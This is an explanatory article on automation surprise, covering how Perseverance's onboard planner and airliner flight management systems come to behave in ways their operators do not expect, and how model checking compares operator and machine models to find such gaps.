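# Automation surprise in spacecraft operations: how operators learn to anticipate onboard autonomy

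## What an automation surprise is, and how a distant spacecraft is operated

An automation surprise is a gap between what people expected an automated system to do and what it did. The term comes from research on airline cockpits, but it also applies to spacecraft. Operators learn what a spacecraft did minutes to days later, and they can inspect it only through telemetry, the data it sends about its state and actions.

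NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, provides a harmless example of automation surprise. Its team had planned a film of dust devils, the small whirlwinds that cross the Martian surface, as an optional activity, which the rover's scheduling software may run if time and energy allow. The software scheduled it, and the rover shot the film two hours earlier than planned. The earlier time suited the observation better, according to Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, a talk at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs the rover. A scientist on the mission was pleased, and wrote that "'optional' is our friend". Nothing had broken and nobody had sent a bad command, but anyone on the team who relied on the plan would have been wrong about what the rover was doing at that hour.

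### Mental models and modes

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on several years of research on airline pilots and attributed automation surprises to a gap in the user's understanding. The pilot misjudges what the automation is set up to do, what it is doing or what it will do next, and is surprised later when the aircraft does something that does not fit. Crews generally noticed their mistake from the aircraft's behavior, for instance when it flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays that showed the state of the automation. Spacecraft operators cannot feel or watch their craft directly, so many of their surprises are retrospective surprises, which they discover only from data received after the event.

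A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do next. It need not include the engineering. Mauro argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that pilots have to know how the system obtains information, what it controls and what targets it is trying to reach. They must then combine that framework with current information, so a prediction can fail even when the framework is sound. A rover operator may understand how the software treats optional activities and still mispredict what the rover will do that day, because its motors were warmer that morning than the team had assumed.

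A mode is a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given input or event. For example, a spacecraft makes a scheduled observation in its normal mode but not in safe mode, a minimal state in which it has stopped its planned work. Mode confusion means acting on the belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. Some mode changes follow directly from a person's command, but Woods and Sarter also describe indirect ones, in which the system changes its own mode because of its internal logic and the conditions it senses. A mission team has mode confusion if it spends a morning on work that relies on yesterday's observations, unaware until the next data arrive that the spacecraft has been in safe mode since before it could make them.

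Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when automation acts without immediately preceding directions, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. Distance creates much of this problem for a spacecraft team, because the spacecraft must act for hours without new directions and its feedback arrives late. The team can still improve its understanding of the software and the quality of the data it requests.

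### Fault, wrong instruction or wrong expectation

Unexpected telemetry does not by itself show its cause. The spacecraft may be faulty, it may have followed a wrong instruction, or it may have worked correctly while its operators expected the wrong thing.

A clear example of a machine fault occurred on 21 November 2026, when the European-Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury. The burn should have lasted 37 minutes. After a scheduled loss of contact, controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the burn had achieved only about 77 percent of the planned change in velocity and that the team traced the shortfall to a software glitch. Mercury's gravity still captured the spacecraft.

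When an instruction is wrong, the software follows it as written and produces the wrong result. Perseverance's scheduling software uses tables prepared on the ground to work out how long to heat a motor or instrument before use. Waldram notes that the scripts producing this heating data were new and imperfect, and that people had to review the output by hand, which was error-prone. If a value in one of these tables is wrong, the motor or instrument will be heated for the wrong length of time even if the software has no bugs.

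The dust devil film and a less welcome discovery by Perseverance's operators both belong to the remaining case, in which the expectation was wrong. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that a person might expect the rover to choose start times that reduce heating or the time its computer is on, and might be surprised by how "dumb" the system is. It usually starts an activity as early as the operators have allowed, even when that wastes energy. This behaviour is not a software defect. The team trained users to expect early starts and built a ground tool that optimises energy within the permitted times.

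In practice, a surprise can have more than one cause. JPL files a report called an ISA ("Incident, Surprise, Anomaly") when something unexpected happens in operations. Between October 2023 and early 2025, Waldram counted 159 of them for Perseverance, 25 of which concerned the new scheduling system. Six of the 25 involved failed activities, and Waldram attributed one and a half of these to the flight software, three and a half to flaws in the heating data, and one to a ground tool process. The fractions appear to come from one activity whose failure to schedule was only partly due to the flight software. Other reports concerned idiosyncrasies of the system, and Waldram's comment on those is "mostly learning".

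Saying that the machine was right means only that it behaved as its designers specified. When shown evidence of trouble, designers told Woods and Sarter that a system had "performed as designed". Woods and Sarter reasonably objected that this reply treats people and technology as separate components, as if one of them must have failed. If software meets its specification and still surprises competent operators week after week, changing the software or its displays may be a better remedy than more training. But people first have to recognise the mismatch, which a search for a broken part will not reveal.

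### Plan, send, wait, plan again

Nobody can steer a Mars rover live. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, which NASA gives as the reason "joy-sticking" is impossible. A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to cross that distance. This delay, called the light time, changes as the planets move. NASA's *Mars Relay Network* gives a range from about 3 minutes to 22.4 minutes one way, so a question and its answer take between 6 and 45 minutes, even with an antenna ready at both ends.

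Operators usually have no link to a distant spacecraft. Mars's rotation leaves a rover without a line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day. Sending commands also requires reserved time on the Deep Space Network, NASA's set of large antennas in California, Spain and Australia. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* describes how engineers end each shift by reviewing a sheet of exact transmission times, so that the antenna on Earth is pointing at Mars when the rover wakes and turns its own antenna towards Earth.

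The rover's direct link to Earth is slow, and JPL expected 99.9 percent of Perseverance's science data to travel through spacecraft orbiting Mars. An orbiter can collect data only during a pass, when it flies over the rover at a predicted time. Some orbiters can forward the data to Earth immediately, while others store them and send them later, after turning their antennas to Earth. The European Trace Gas Orbiter, which carries the most data, makes two to four passes a day. Downlink, the receipt of data on Earth, therefore happens in batches, and operators do not learn of an event that occurs just after a pass until the next contact at the earliest.

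Operators count days in sols, or Martian days. A sol lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, so morning at the rover's site comes some 40 minutes later each day by the clocks in California. NASA's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, written by a student who kept the planning team's notes, describes the work for one sol. The team meets to review the previous plan and the decisions now due. Longer-range planning has already settled much of the new plan, and the team spends about two hours choosing targets, adjusting times and moving lower-priority items to another day. They usually don't get confirmation that yesterday's plan ran successfully until around the end of those two hours, so they begin today's plan on an assumption about yesterday's. They then check that the rover will have enough power left, and arrange for it to send first the data needed for the next decisions, such as images of a possible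 drilling site. The note-taker finishes about six hours after the start, and others send the plan to Mars.

Telemetry is partial by design, because the links have limits and the team has ranked the data. The team also does not plan every sol separately. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by 25 September 2025 Perseverance had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols with its new scheduling software, an average of 1.7 sols per plan. When a plan spans several sols, the later ones normally begin before the team has sent a new plan in response to the earlier ones.

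The command cycle takes longer for more distant spacecraft. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, was reaching one light-day from Earth in November 2026. At that distance, operators must wait two days to see any effect of a command. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the team learned on 14 November that the spacecraft had stopped sending science and engineering data.

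### From timed sequences to an onboard planner

Operators have traditionally sent a spacecraft a command sequence, a list of commands, usually with fixed times, that it executes as written. Mars rovers have used a layered version. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes a master sequence that wakes the rover and shuts it down at set times and starts other sequences, each of which runs an activity such as a drive. The team on the ground fixes the timing, order and heating in advance. Since they can't know exactly how long a drive will take on unfamiliar terrain, they assume a long one and add margin. When the drive ends early, the rover idles until the next item is due. In a study of the older Curiosity rover that Parjan and Gaines cite, activities used on average 28 percent less than their allotted resources. This approach is wasteful, but it lets operators know the rover's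 schedule for the day in advance.

Fault protection consists of onboard rules that detect trouble and respond without waiting for the ground. Outside critical events, its main purpose is to put the spacecraft in a safe state in which it can still receive commands, according to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995). In this state, called safe mode, the spacecraft stops its planned work, protects itself and waits for instructions. On 30 October 2026, a regular signal from one of Perseverance's relay radios to its main computer stopped, and fault protection put the rover into safe mode. David (2026) recounts in *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity's Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues* that the backup radio was producing only about half its expected power, so engineers switched both off. That left only the slow direct link to Earth and halted science. Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars*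 that on 20 November the team still hoped to resume science by the end of the month.

A spacecraft can enter safe mode without a hardware failure, because the rules respond to perceived faults. NASA's design principles also allow for an operational mistake putting a spacecraft in safe mode. When a team finds its spacecraft in this state, it cannot yet rule out any of the three possible causes of a surprise.

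Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has normally worked without a master sequence. The team sends a file of activities, giving each a window of permitted times and any conditions, such as "take these images only after the drive". The flight software, which runs on the spacecraft, includes a planner that decides which activities to run and when, within those constraints, and an executive that carries out the resulting schedule. The executive starts activities, brings one forward if the previous one ends early, and delays one if a motor is still too cold. JPL uses the name Simple Planner for the whole scheduling system, including the ground tools and procedures.

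*Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes a day when activities finish early. The ground plan allows a long period for heating, then a drive, more margin and a science observation, after which the ground model predicts that the rover will be out of resources. On Mars, the motors warm up sooner than predicted, so the drive starts early. The drive also takes less time than expected, so the observation starts earlier too. The planner uses the remaining time and energy to add an optional observation that the ground model had no resources for. Under a master sequence, the rover would have been idle during the time saved.

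The same flexibility makes prediction harder, because the team's plan sets only what may happen, and the outcome depends on temperatures, battery charge and activity durations that nobody on Earth knows in advance. A small difference in one activity can affect later ones, since finishing early or late changes the time available to them, and the software may then revise the schedule. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), a later talk with the same title, reports that Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, and each revision can change the rest of the day. But Hazelrig and colleagues argue that daylight, shared equipment and the time windows set by scientists usually determine the general layout of a day, so the team simulates the most likely version instead of every possible one. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities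 ran successfully. An operator could have correctly predicted that the dust devil film would run and still have been wrong about the time by two hours.

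## How cockpit automation came to surprise pilots

Airline pilots had to predict the behaviour of automation decades before rover operators did. Much of the research on automation surprise concerns the flight management system, a set of cockpit computers and controls that helps pilots plan a flight, navigate and monitor progress. It can also fly the aircraft along the planned path.

### Why the system has so many modes

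Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how pilots instruct the automation on the Boeing 737-300. They use a keyboard and small screen to enter a route, with altitudes and speeds for points along it. They use a separate panel of knobs and buttons to choose a mode and set a single target, such as a heading. In the most automatic modes, the system works through all the stored targets without further input. "Lateral navigation" follows the route across the ground, and "vertical navigation" follows the planned climb and descent. If air traffic control asks for a quick change, the pilot can switch to a simpler mode that holds one heading or climbs to one altitude.

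Cockpit automation has many modes for practical reasons. Pilots can use a stored plan on a long cruise, but they need modes they can set in seconds during a busy approach to an airport. Airlines also want different features, and the most precise or economical way to fly depends on the circumstances. Pilots had at least five ways just to change altitude. A cockpit has too little room for a separate control for each function, so many controls do different jobs depending on the mode. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares these controls to a universal remote, which can turn off the television when someone is trying to turn on the DVD player.

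In the late 1980s Earl Wiener, who studied Boeing 757 crews, summed up his results in the three questions he said pilots asked most often about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? About 55 percent of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods later added a fourth question: how in the world did I get into that mode?

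### What pilots reported, and what they did in a simulator

Wiener's ratings did not show what had surprised the pilots, so Sarter and Woods asked for particular incidents. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. Of these pilots, 67 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Among the 104 who had come from cockpits with conventional dials, 54 percent reported this poor understanding, compared with 11 percent of the 19 who had already flown a "glass cockpit", one with electronic displays. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents are more informative than the percentages.

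Vertical navigation caused the most trouble. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not visualise the path the computer had calculated, and so could not always anticipate or understand what it did to follow it. One crew had entered a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet. Air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000, but they did not change the entry. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why and started the descent, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The aircraft then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

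Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. A further 54 concerned data that the system rejected, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered ordinary tasks, but gaps in their understanding remained in the last sessions. A pilot could describe what the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, does during a normal take-off, but not work out what it would do if the crew abandoned the take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but fails to use when it matters.

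To find out whether experienced pilots had similar gaps, the researchers put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around problems from the survey and the training sessions. In quiet periods, they asked the pilot what the system would do next, or how it would respond to some event.

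Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine work such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach. The serious gaps appeared in three unusual situations in which a pilot has little time:

- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines to take-off thrust, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, they advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection when they described what they would do. Of the four who included it, one knew it only as standard procedure.
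- **Leaving an automatic approach to avoid other traffic.** Three pilots knew all three ways of switching off the approach mode. Fourteen suggested at least one method that would not have worked.
- **Losing the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway.** Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display from which the indication had vanished. About half did not know what the loss would lead the system to do.

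The take-off result depends on what pilots said they would do. Two of them argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted they would have done this in a real take-off, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. The sample was also small. But the pilots' comments support the finding that routine flying had hidden these gaps. One told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experience in airline service made a major difference to performance on only three of the tasks.

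### How a surprise develops

Many surprises begin when the system changes mode without a direct command. For example, a pilot may select a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb. If the climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though nobody has touched a control.

A less obvious mode change contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. In the A320's "open descent" mode, the engines go to idle, the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose, and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the stored plan. A pilot can start this mode by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But when the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, choosing a lower one starts the mode without the knob being pulled. Sarter and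 Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to its target, and so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the change only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

A pilot can miss a mode change even when the cockpit displays it. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research finding that 30 to 40 percent of changes in the displayed mode go undetected, although a green box briefly highlights each one. To predict the flight path, the pilot also has to combine the mode with the target altitude, which may be on the panel or on one of the small screen's many pages. Automation can also remove older cues, such as the movement of the throttle levers.

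Routine flying does little to correct an oversimplified mental model. Pilots tend to rely on a few familiar modes, which work well on most flights, and they return to simpler controls when a situation becomes complicated. They can therefore fly for years without meeting a case that contradicts their beliefs. According to the same Boeing research, some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the stored flight plan. Their predictions can be correct until they use a mode that takes its target from somewhere else. Weak feedback also makes it harder to learn from a surprise, because the pilot may never find out which mode or target caused it.

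Pilots can also misjudge how the automation will handle an instruction. In the simulator, five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at least once entered a new target without switching on a mode to pursue it, and some were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods compare this with giving a new altitude to a human copilot, who would understand that the aircraft should go there. The flight management system needs a separate command. On one aircraft, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent. A speed of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same, so a pilot who overlooked the display's mode could enter the wrong one.

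These weaknesses cause the most trouble when the crew is busiest. As a situation becomes more unusual or urgent, people have more to monitor and communicate, and they have to do the extra work of managing the automation at the same time. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. In later work, they drew on incidents and simulations of complete flights, and found that most breakdowns between crew and automation had no significant consequences because skilled people compensated for them. In a few cases, a minor event grew into an accident through a series of small misunderstandings, each of which the crew could in principle have corrected.

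### Wrong model or wrong information

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, attribute mistaken expectations to either a wrong mental model or a sound model applied to wrong information. The information can be wrong because a sensor has failed, or because the pilot looked at the wrong data or misread them.

Training in how each mode works can correct a pilot's mistaken idea of the automation, but a pilot who understands the modes and has missed a change between them needs a clearer display. Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that predict where the aircraft will go as currently programmed, so that the crew can see a mistake before the aircraft acts on it.

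Trippe and Mauro examined 234 surprises that US airline crews reported in 2012 to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a national collection of incident reports. In 64 percent of cases, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. The researchers could identify the trigger for 213 of the surprises, and in 66 percent of these, pilots had made an error in operating the automation. Pilots rarely made these errors without outside pressure. In just over half of the error cases, they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. Better training and displays would not remove the pressure from air traffic control, so Trippe and Mauro also recommend changing arrival and approach procedures so that controllers make fewer awkward requests.

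Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested pilots' mental models more directly. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of surprises in which the automation had worked properly and asked them to explain what had happened. They could use the answers from 178 of them, each of whom had considered three of five events.

| What surprised the crew | What explains it | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
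|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flew through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway | It approached too fast or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| It kept climbing after the pilot had set a lower altitude | It was already capturing the previous altitude and ignored the new one | 49% |
| It flew straight on after take-off when the pilot had selected a turn | It does not accept a turn until it reaches a certain height | 48% |
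| It did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so it held its last heading | 29% |
| It missed altitude limits during a planned descent | Its position, speed and height made them unattainable, by a calculation the pilot cannot see | 21% |

Pilots did best on the event that could also happen in manual flight, and worst where the explanation depended on hidden data and calculations. Rank, years of flying, flight hours and the source of their automation training did not predict how well they did. The test was limited because some pilots were reasoning about aircraft they did not fly, and none had a cockpit display to consult. Even so, it suggests that the two causes reinforce each other over time. If a display hides the reasons for an action, the pilot lacks information during that flight and has little from which to build a better mental model for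 the next one.

### How often surprises happen

De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* (2017) and estimated that each pilot has about three surprises a year, and one serious enough to report every one to three years. Fewer than 10 percent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours. The effect of experience does not necessarily conflict with the results of the written test, because pilots may learn to avoid a troublesome situation without learning its cause.

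The Dutch survey prompted a similar survey in Brazil. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* reports that 145 pilots averaged about two mode confusions a year, and that less experienced pilots were again more likely to have them. Mode confusion is only one source of surprise, so one would expect a lower number than in the Dutch survey. Both surveys rely on pilots' memories and cannot count mismatches the pilots never noticed.

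The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, found that investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27 percent of the accidents it reviewed. This figure does not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary flying, where most do no harm. The group was updating a 1996 report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it concluded that better displays and training had only partly solved mode confusion. Sarter and Woods were members, so the conclusion is not entirely independent of their earlier work, although the group used a much wider range of data.

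Some airlines had responded to the problem by requiring pilots to call out every mode change. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group examined observers' accounts of normal flights and found that correct callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews from mode confusion. Pilots avoided confusion by anticipating what a mode would do, which took more knowledge and more thorough briefings than the procedures required. Many had to acquire that knowledge after training. The group cites a Boeing survey in which 61 percent of pilots reported repeated difficulty with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft type, and only 25 percent said they had been adequately prepared.

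### Whether "mode confusion" explains anything

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and others object that terms such as "mode confusion", "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" may relabel an event without explaining it. If an investigator uses "mode confusion" to mean that a crew acted as if the aircraft were in a different mode, it is circular to say that mode confusion caused them to act that way. This explanation also attributes the problem to the pilots' thinking and leaves out why their actions made sense to them in that cockpit.

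De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations. In the complacency model, pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it properly. A surprise should then reduce their trust considerably, and an alarm or a colleague should often alert them to it. In the sensemaking model, people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, so they can discover it themselves and need not lose trust. The answers favoured sensemaking, as 59 percent of pilots reported no loss of trust after their latest surprise and 89 percent had noticed it themselves.

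This evidence is weaker than it looks. Pilots may best remember the surprises they discovered themselves. In the incident reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, air traffic control noticed the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20 percent of cases. The sensemaking model also predicts that pilots will mainly blame their own lack of knowledge, but they most often cited a system malfunction, in 63 percent of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker counted these answers as a lack of understanding, partly because aircraft systems are so reliable. They may be right, but the survey could not establish whether the equipment had failed in any particular case.

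Sarter and Woods had accepted part of the objection in 1993. They described "situation awareness" as just a label for several mental processes, such as directing attention and keeping track of what influences the automation, and urged researchers to study those processes. Their simulator findings do not depend on the label, because they asked pilots to predict what the automation would do and compared the answers with how it works. A wrong prediction reveals a gap in the pilot's mental model before any accident and shows in which situation the gap could matter. Researchers have used formal models to make the same comparison systematically, including for an altitude deviation by an MD-88 airliner.

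The objection is therefore sound when an explanation stops at "mode confusion", but the term is still useful for classifying events. To explain a particular case, an investigator has to establish which mode the crew expected, what changed the mode and what the displays showed at the time.

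## Comparing the operator's model with the machine's, state by state

Sarter and Woods could ask pilots about only a few situations during an hour-long simulated flight. Once someone has written precise descriptions of an operator's expectations and a system's behaviour, a computer can compare the two in every situation the descriptions allow.

### Two state machines side by side

Analysts usually write the operator's model and the machine's as state machines. A state machine has a set of states, a starting state and rules that give the next state after each event. A mental model can take the same form because a person also keeps track of a state ("the autopilot will level off at 5,000 feet") and updates it when something happens. The person's version is normally smaller because it leaves out details that make no difference to the task, so an omission does not by itself cause a surprise.

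To compare the two models, the analyst starts them in matching states and applies the same events to both. Each step produces a pair of states, the one the machine is in and the one the operator believes it is in. A pair is reachable if some series of events leads to it from the start. A surprise is possible if the states in a reachable pair differ in a way that matters, such as whether an aircraft will stop climbing.

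If both machines have a finite number of states, a program can try every event in every reachable pair of states until it finds no new pairs. This search is called model checking. When the program reaches a pair that breaks a stated rule, it prints the events that led there. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), the computer scientist John Rushby applied the technique to mental models. He accepted that a test pilot in a simulator behaves more like an airline pilot than any state machine does. But test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences, and experience with computer hardware and communication protocols suggested that a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more problems than partial testing under realistic conditions.

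### The MD-88 that climbed past its altitude

Rushby's example was one of five altitude deviations observed in a NASA study reported by Everett Palmer. In the study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. One mode holds a chosen rate of climb, another holds a chosen airspeed, and a third keeps the aircraft level. The pilot can also arm "altitude capture", which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a selected altitude. When the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a fourth pitch mode, called levelling mode here, which flies a smooth curve onto the target. The autopilot disarms altitude capture at the same moment.

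The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when they were cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered levelling mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of levelling mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed its target he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

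His diagnosis was also mistaken, because capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. The only sign of this vulnerability was a small display window that changed from "ALT" to blank. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes the same problem. Turning the wheel normally changes the rate of climb towards the selected altitude, but during a capture it sends the aircraft away from that altitude.

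Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. Four of the six events in his model are pilot actions: selecting any of the three ordinary pitch modes, or pressing the capture button. The other two are nearing the target altitude and reaching it. He left out speeds, climb rates and actual altitudes because the problem lay in the mode changes.

His version of the pilot's mental model has a single variable, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on or off, and arriving at the target turns it off, but coming near the target doesn't change it. A pilot who knows about levelling mode could still reason this way by treating the mode as a detail of how capture works.

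The rule to check, called an invariant, must hold in every reachable pair:

*the pilot expects a stop* = (*capture is armed* **or** *the pitch mode is levelling*)

The right-hand side gives the conditions under which the autopilot will in fact stop the climb. A search program called Murφ took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer to find a series of events that breaks the rule:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture | Pilot expects a stop | Autopilot will stop |
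|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears target | Levelling | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | Yes | **No** |

### Repairing the design

Palmer and the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson had already found this flaw by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target and holds it. With that change, the captain would have altered the rate of climb by turning the wheel, but capture would have stayed armed.

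Rushby made the change, ran the search again and found a different error. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot now disarmed capture, but the pilot would still expect it to work when the climb resumed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects but had not reported this one. Rushby decided that altitude hold should suspend the capture without cancelling it. A third search showed that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling would expect this to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. He made the button do nothing in that mode. The program then explored all seven reachable states and found no error.

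That last repair changed the pilot's model as well as the autopilot, since Rushby's final version assumes the pilot knows that the button has no effect during levelling. Someone would have to teach pilots this or show it on a display.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment, which produced many errors. The errors disappeared when he added a light showing whether capture was armed, had the pilot look at it before every action, and required the two models to agree only after those actions. A rover operator works from delayed telemetry and has no equivalent of that light.

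The original flaw was already known, so finding it again is weak evidence for the method. The side effect that the manual examination had not reported is better evidence. Rushby cautioned that he did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so his repairs illustrate a technique and are not recommendations for the MD-88.

### When a simplified model is good enough

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a more general test in 2002, for deciding whether a simplified user model is adequate for a particular task. The analyst first sorts the machine's states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart. For a pilot who has to stop at 5,000 feet, "will stop" and "will not stop" belong in separate classes, but two pitch modes that both lead to a stop can share one. The user model is adequate if the user, relying on it and on what the interface shows, can always tell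 which class the machine is in and which class it will enter next. Running the two models together can reveal three kinds of failure:

- In an error state, the user model places the machine in one class when it is really in another. The last row of the MD-88 table is an example.
- In a restricting state, the user can trigger a change in the machine that is missing from the user model. The user may trigger it by accident, or never learn that it is available.
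- In an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the machine will not make. A pilot who believed that the capture button always works would meet this failure in Rushby's final design.

Some interfaces hide so much that no user model can pass the test. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, gives an example from the aircraft's trim system, which tilts the horizontal tail to raise or lower the nose. If the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, pulling back on the control column trips a switch that stops the motor. MCAS, an automatic function added to the 737 MAX, disables that switch while it is active. The pilot feels the nose going down in both cases, may not know which system is responsible, and so cannot predict whether pulling back will help. The machine's response therefore appears random to the pilot, although the designers could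 predict it exactly.

Barshi and colleagues suggest a prominent mode display, an alert or pilot education as remedies. With education alone, pilots would have known that pulling back might fail, but not whether it would fail this time. The analysis came after the two fatal accidents, so it shows that a model can expose such a conflict, but not that designers would have noticed it in time.

### A worked example for an onboard planner

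This example is much simpler than any real planner. An optional activity may run only if the battery is at least 55 percent charged. The operator believes that the forecast made on the ground determines whether the activity runs, but the planner uses the charge measured on the rover.

| Ground forecast | Measured charge | Operator expects | Planner's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 60% | Runs | Runs it |
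| 50% | 52% | Does not run | Leaves it out |
| 52% | 58% | Does not run | **Runs it** |
| 58% | 52% | Runs | **Leaves it out** |

The operator's rule requires a forecast of at least 55 percent, and the planner's requires a measurement of at least 55 percent, so the rules give different results whenever one number is below the threshold and the other is not. With a forecast of 52 percent and a measurement of 58, the rover carries out an activity that the operator has ruled out. The two models can reach this pair of states, and the pair is an error state in Degani and Heymann's sense if the activity matters to the day's work.

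An operator could easily hold this belief because it was correct under the older way of working. According to JPL slides on the onboard planner, the Curiosity team once had to drop an activity and shorten others because the planned battery charge was too low. The slides also compare predicted with actual charge, and another version (JPL, 2022) gives a maximum difference of 20 percent. The six-point gap in the example is modest by comparison.

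The fix is to add one variable, *m*, to the operator's model and make the activity depend on it. Both rules are then *m* ≥ 55, so they agree in all four rows. Research on explaining planners uses a similar step, called model reconciliation.

The operator still does not know *m* when the team sends the plan. With a forecast of 52 percent, the operator's corrected prediction is that the activity may run, and the forecast helps in judging how likely that is. The operator can then avoid planning other work that depends on the activity being left out. If the operator still predicts wrongly, the cause will be missing information rather than a mistaken idea of how the planner decides.

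Rushby suggested checking the mental model that pilots bring from one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against the behaviour of another, such as the A340, to find what conversion training should cover. The same comparison would suit a mission replacing timed sequences with an onboard planner. The team could write down the rules that operators learned under the old system, check them against the planner's behaviour and train operators on the cases where the two differ.

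### Spacecraft applications and the limits of the method

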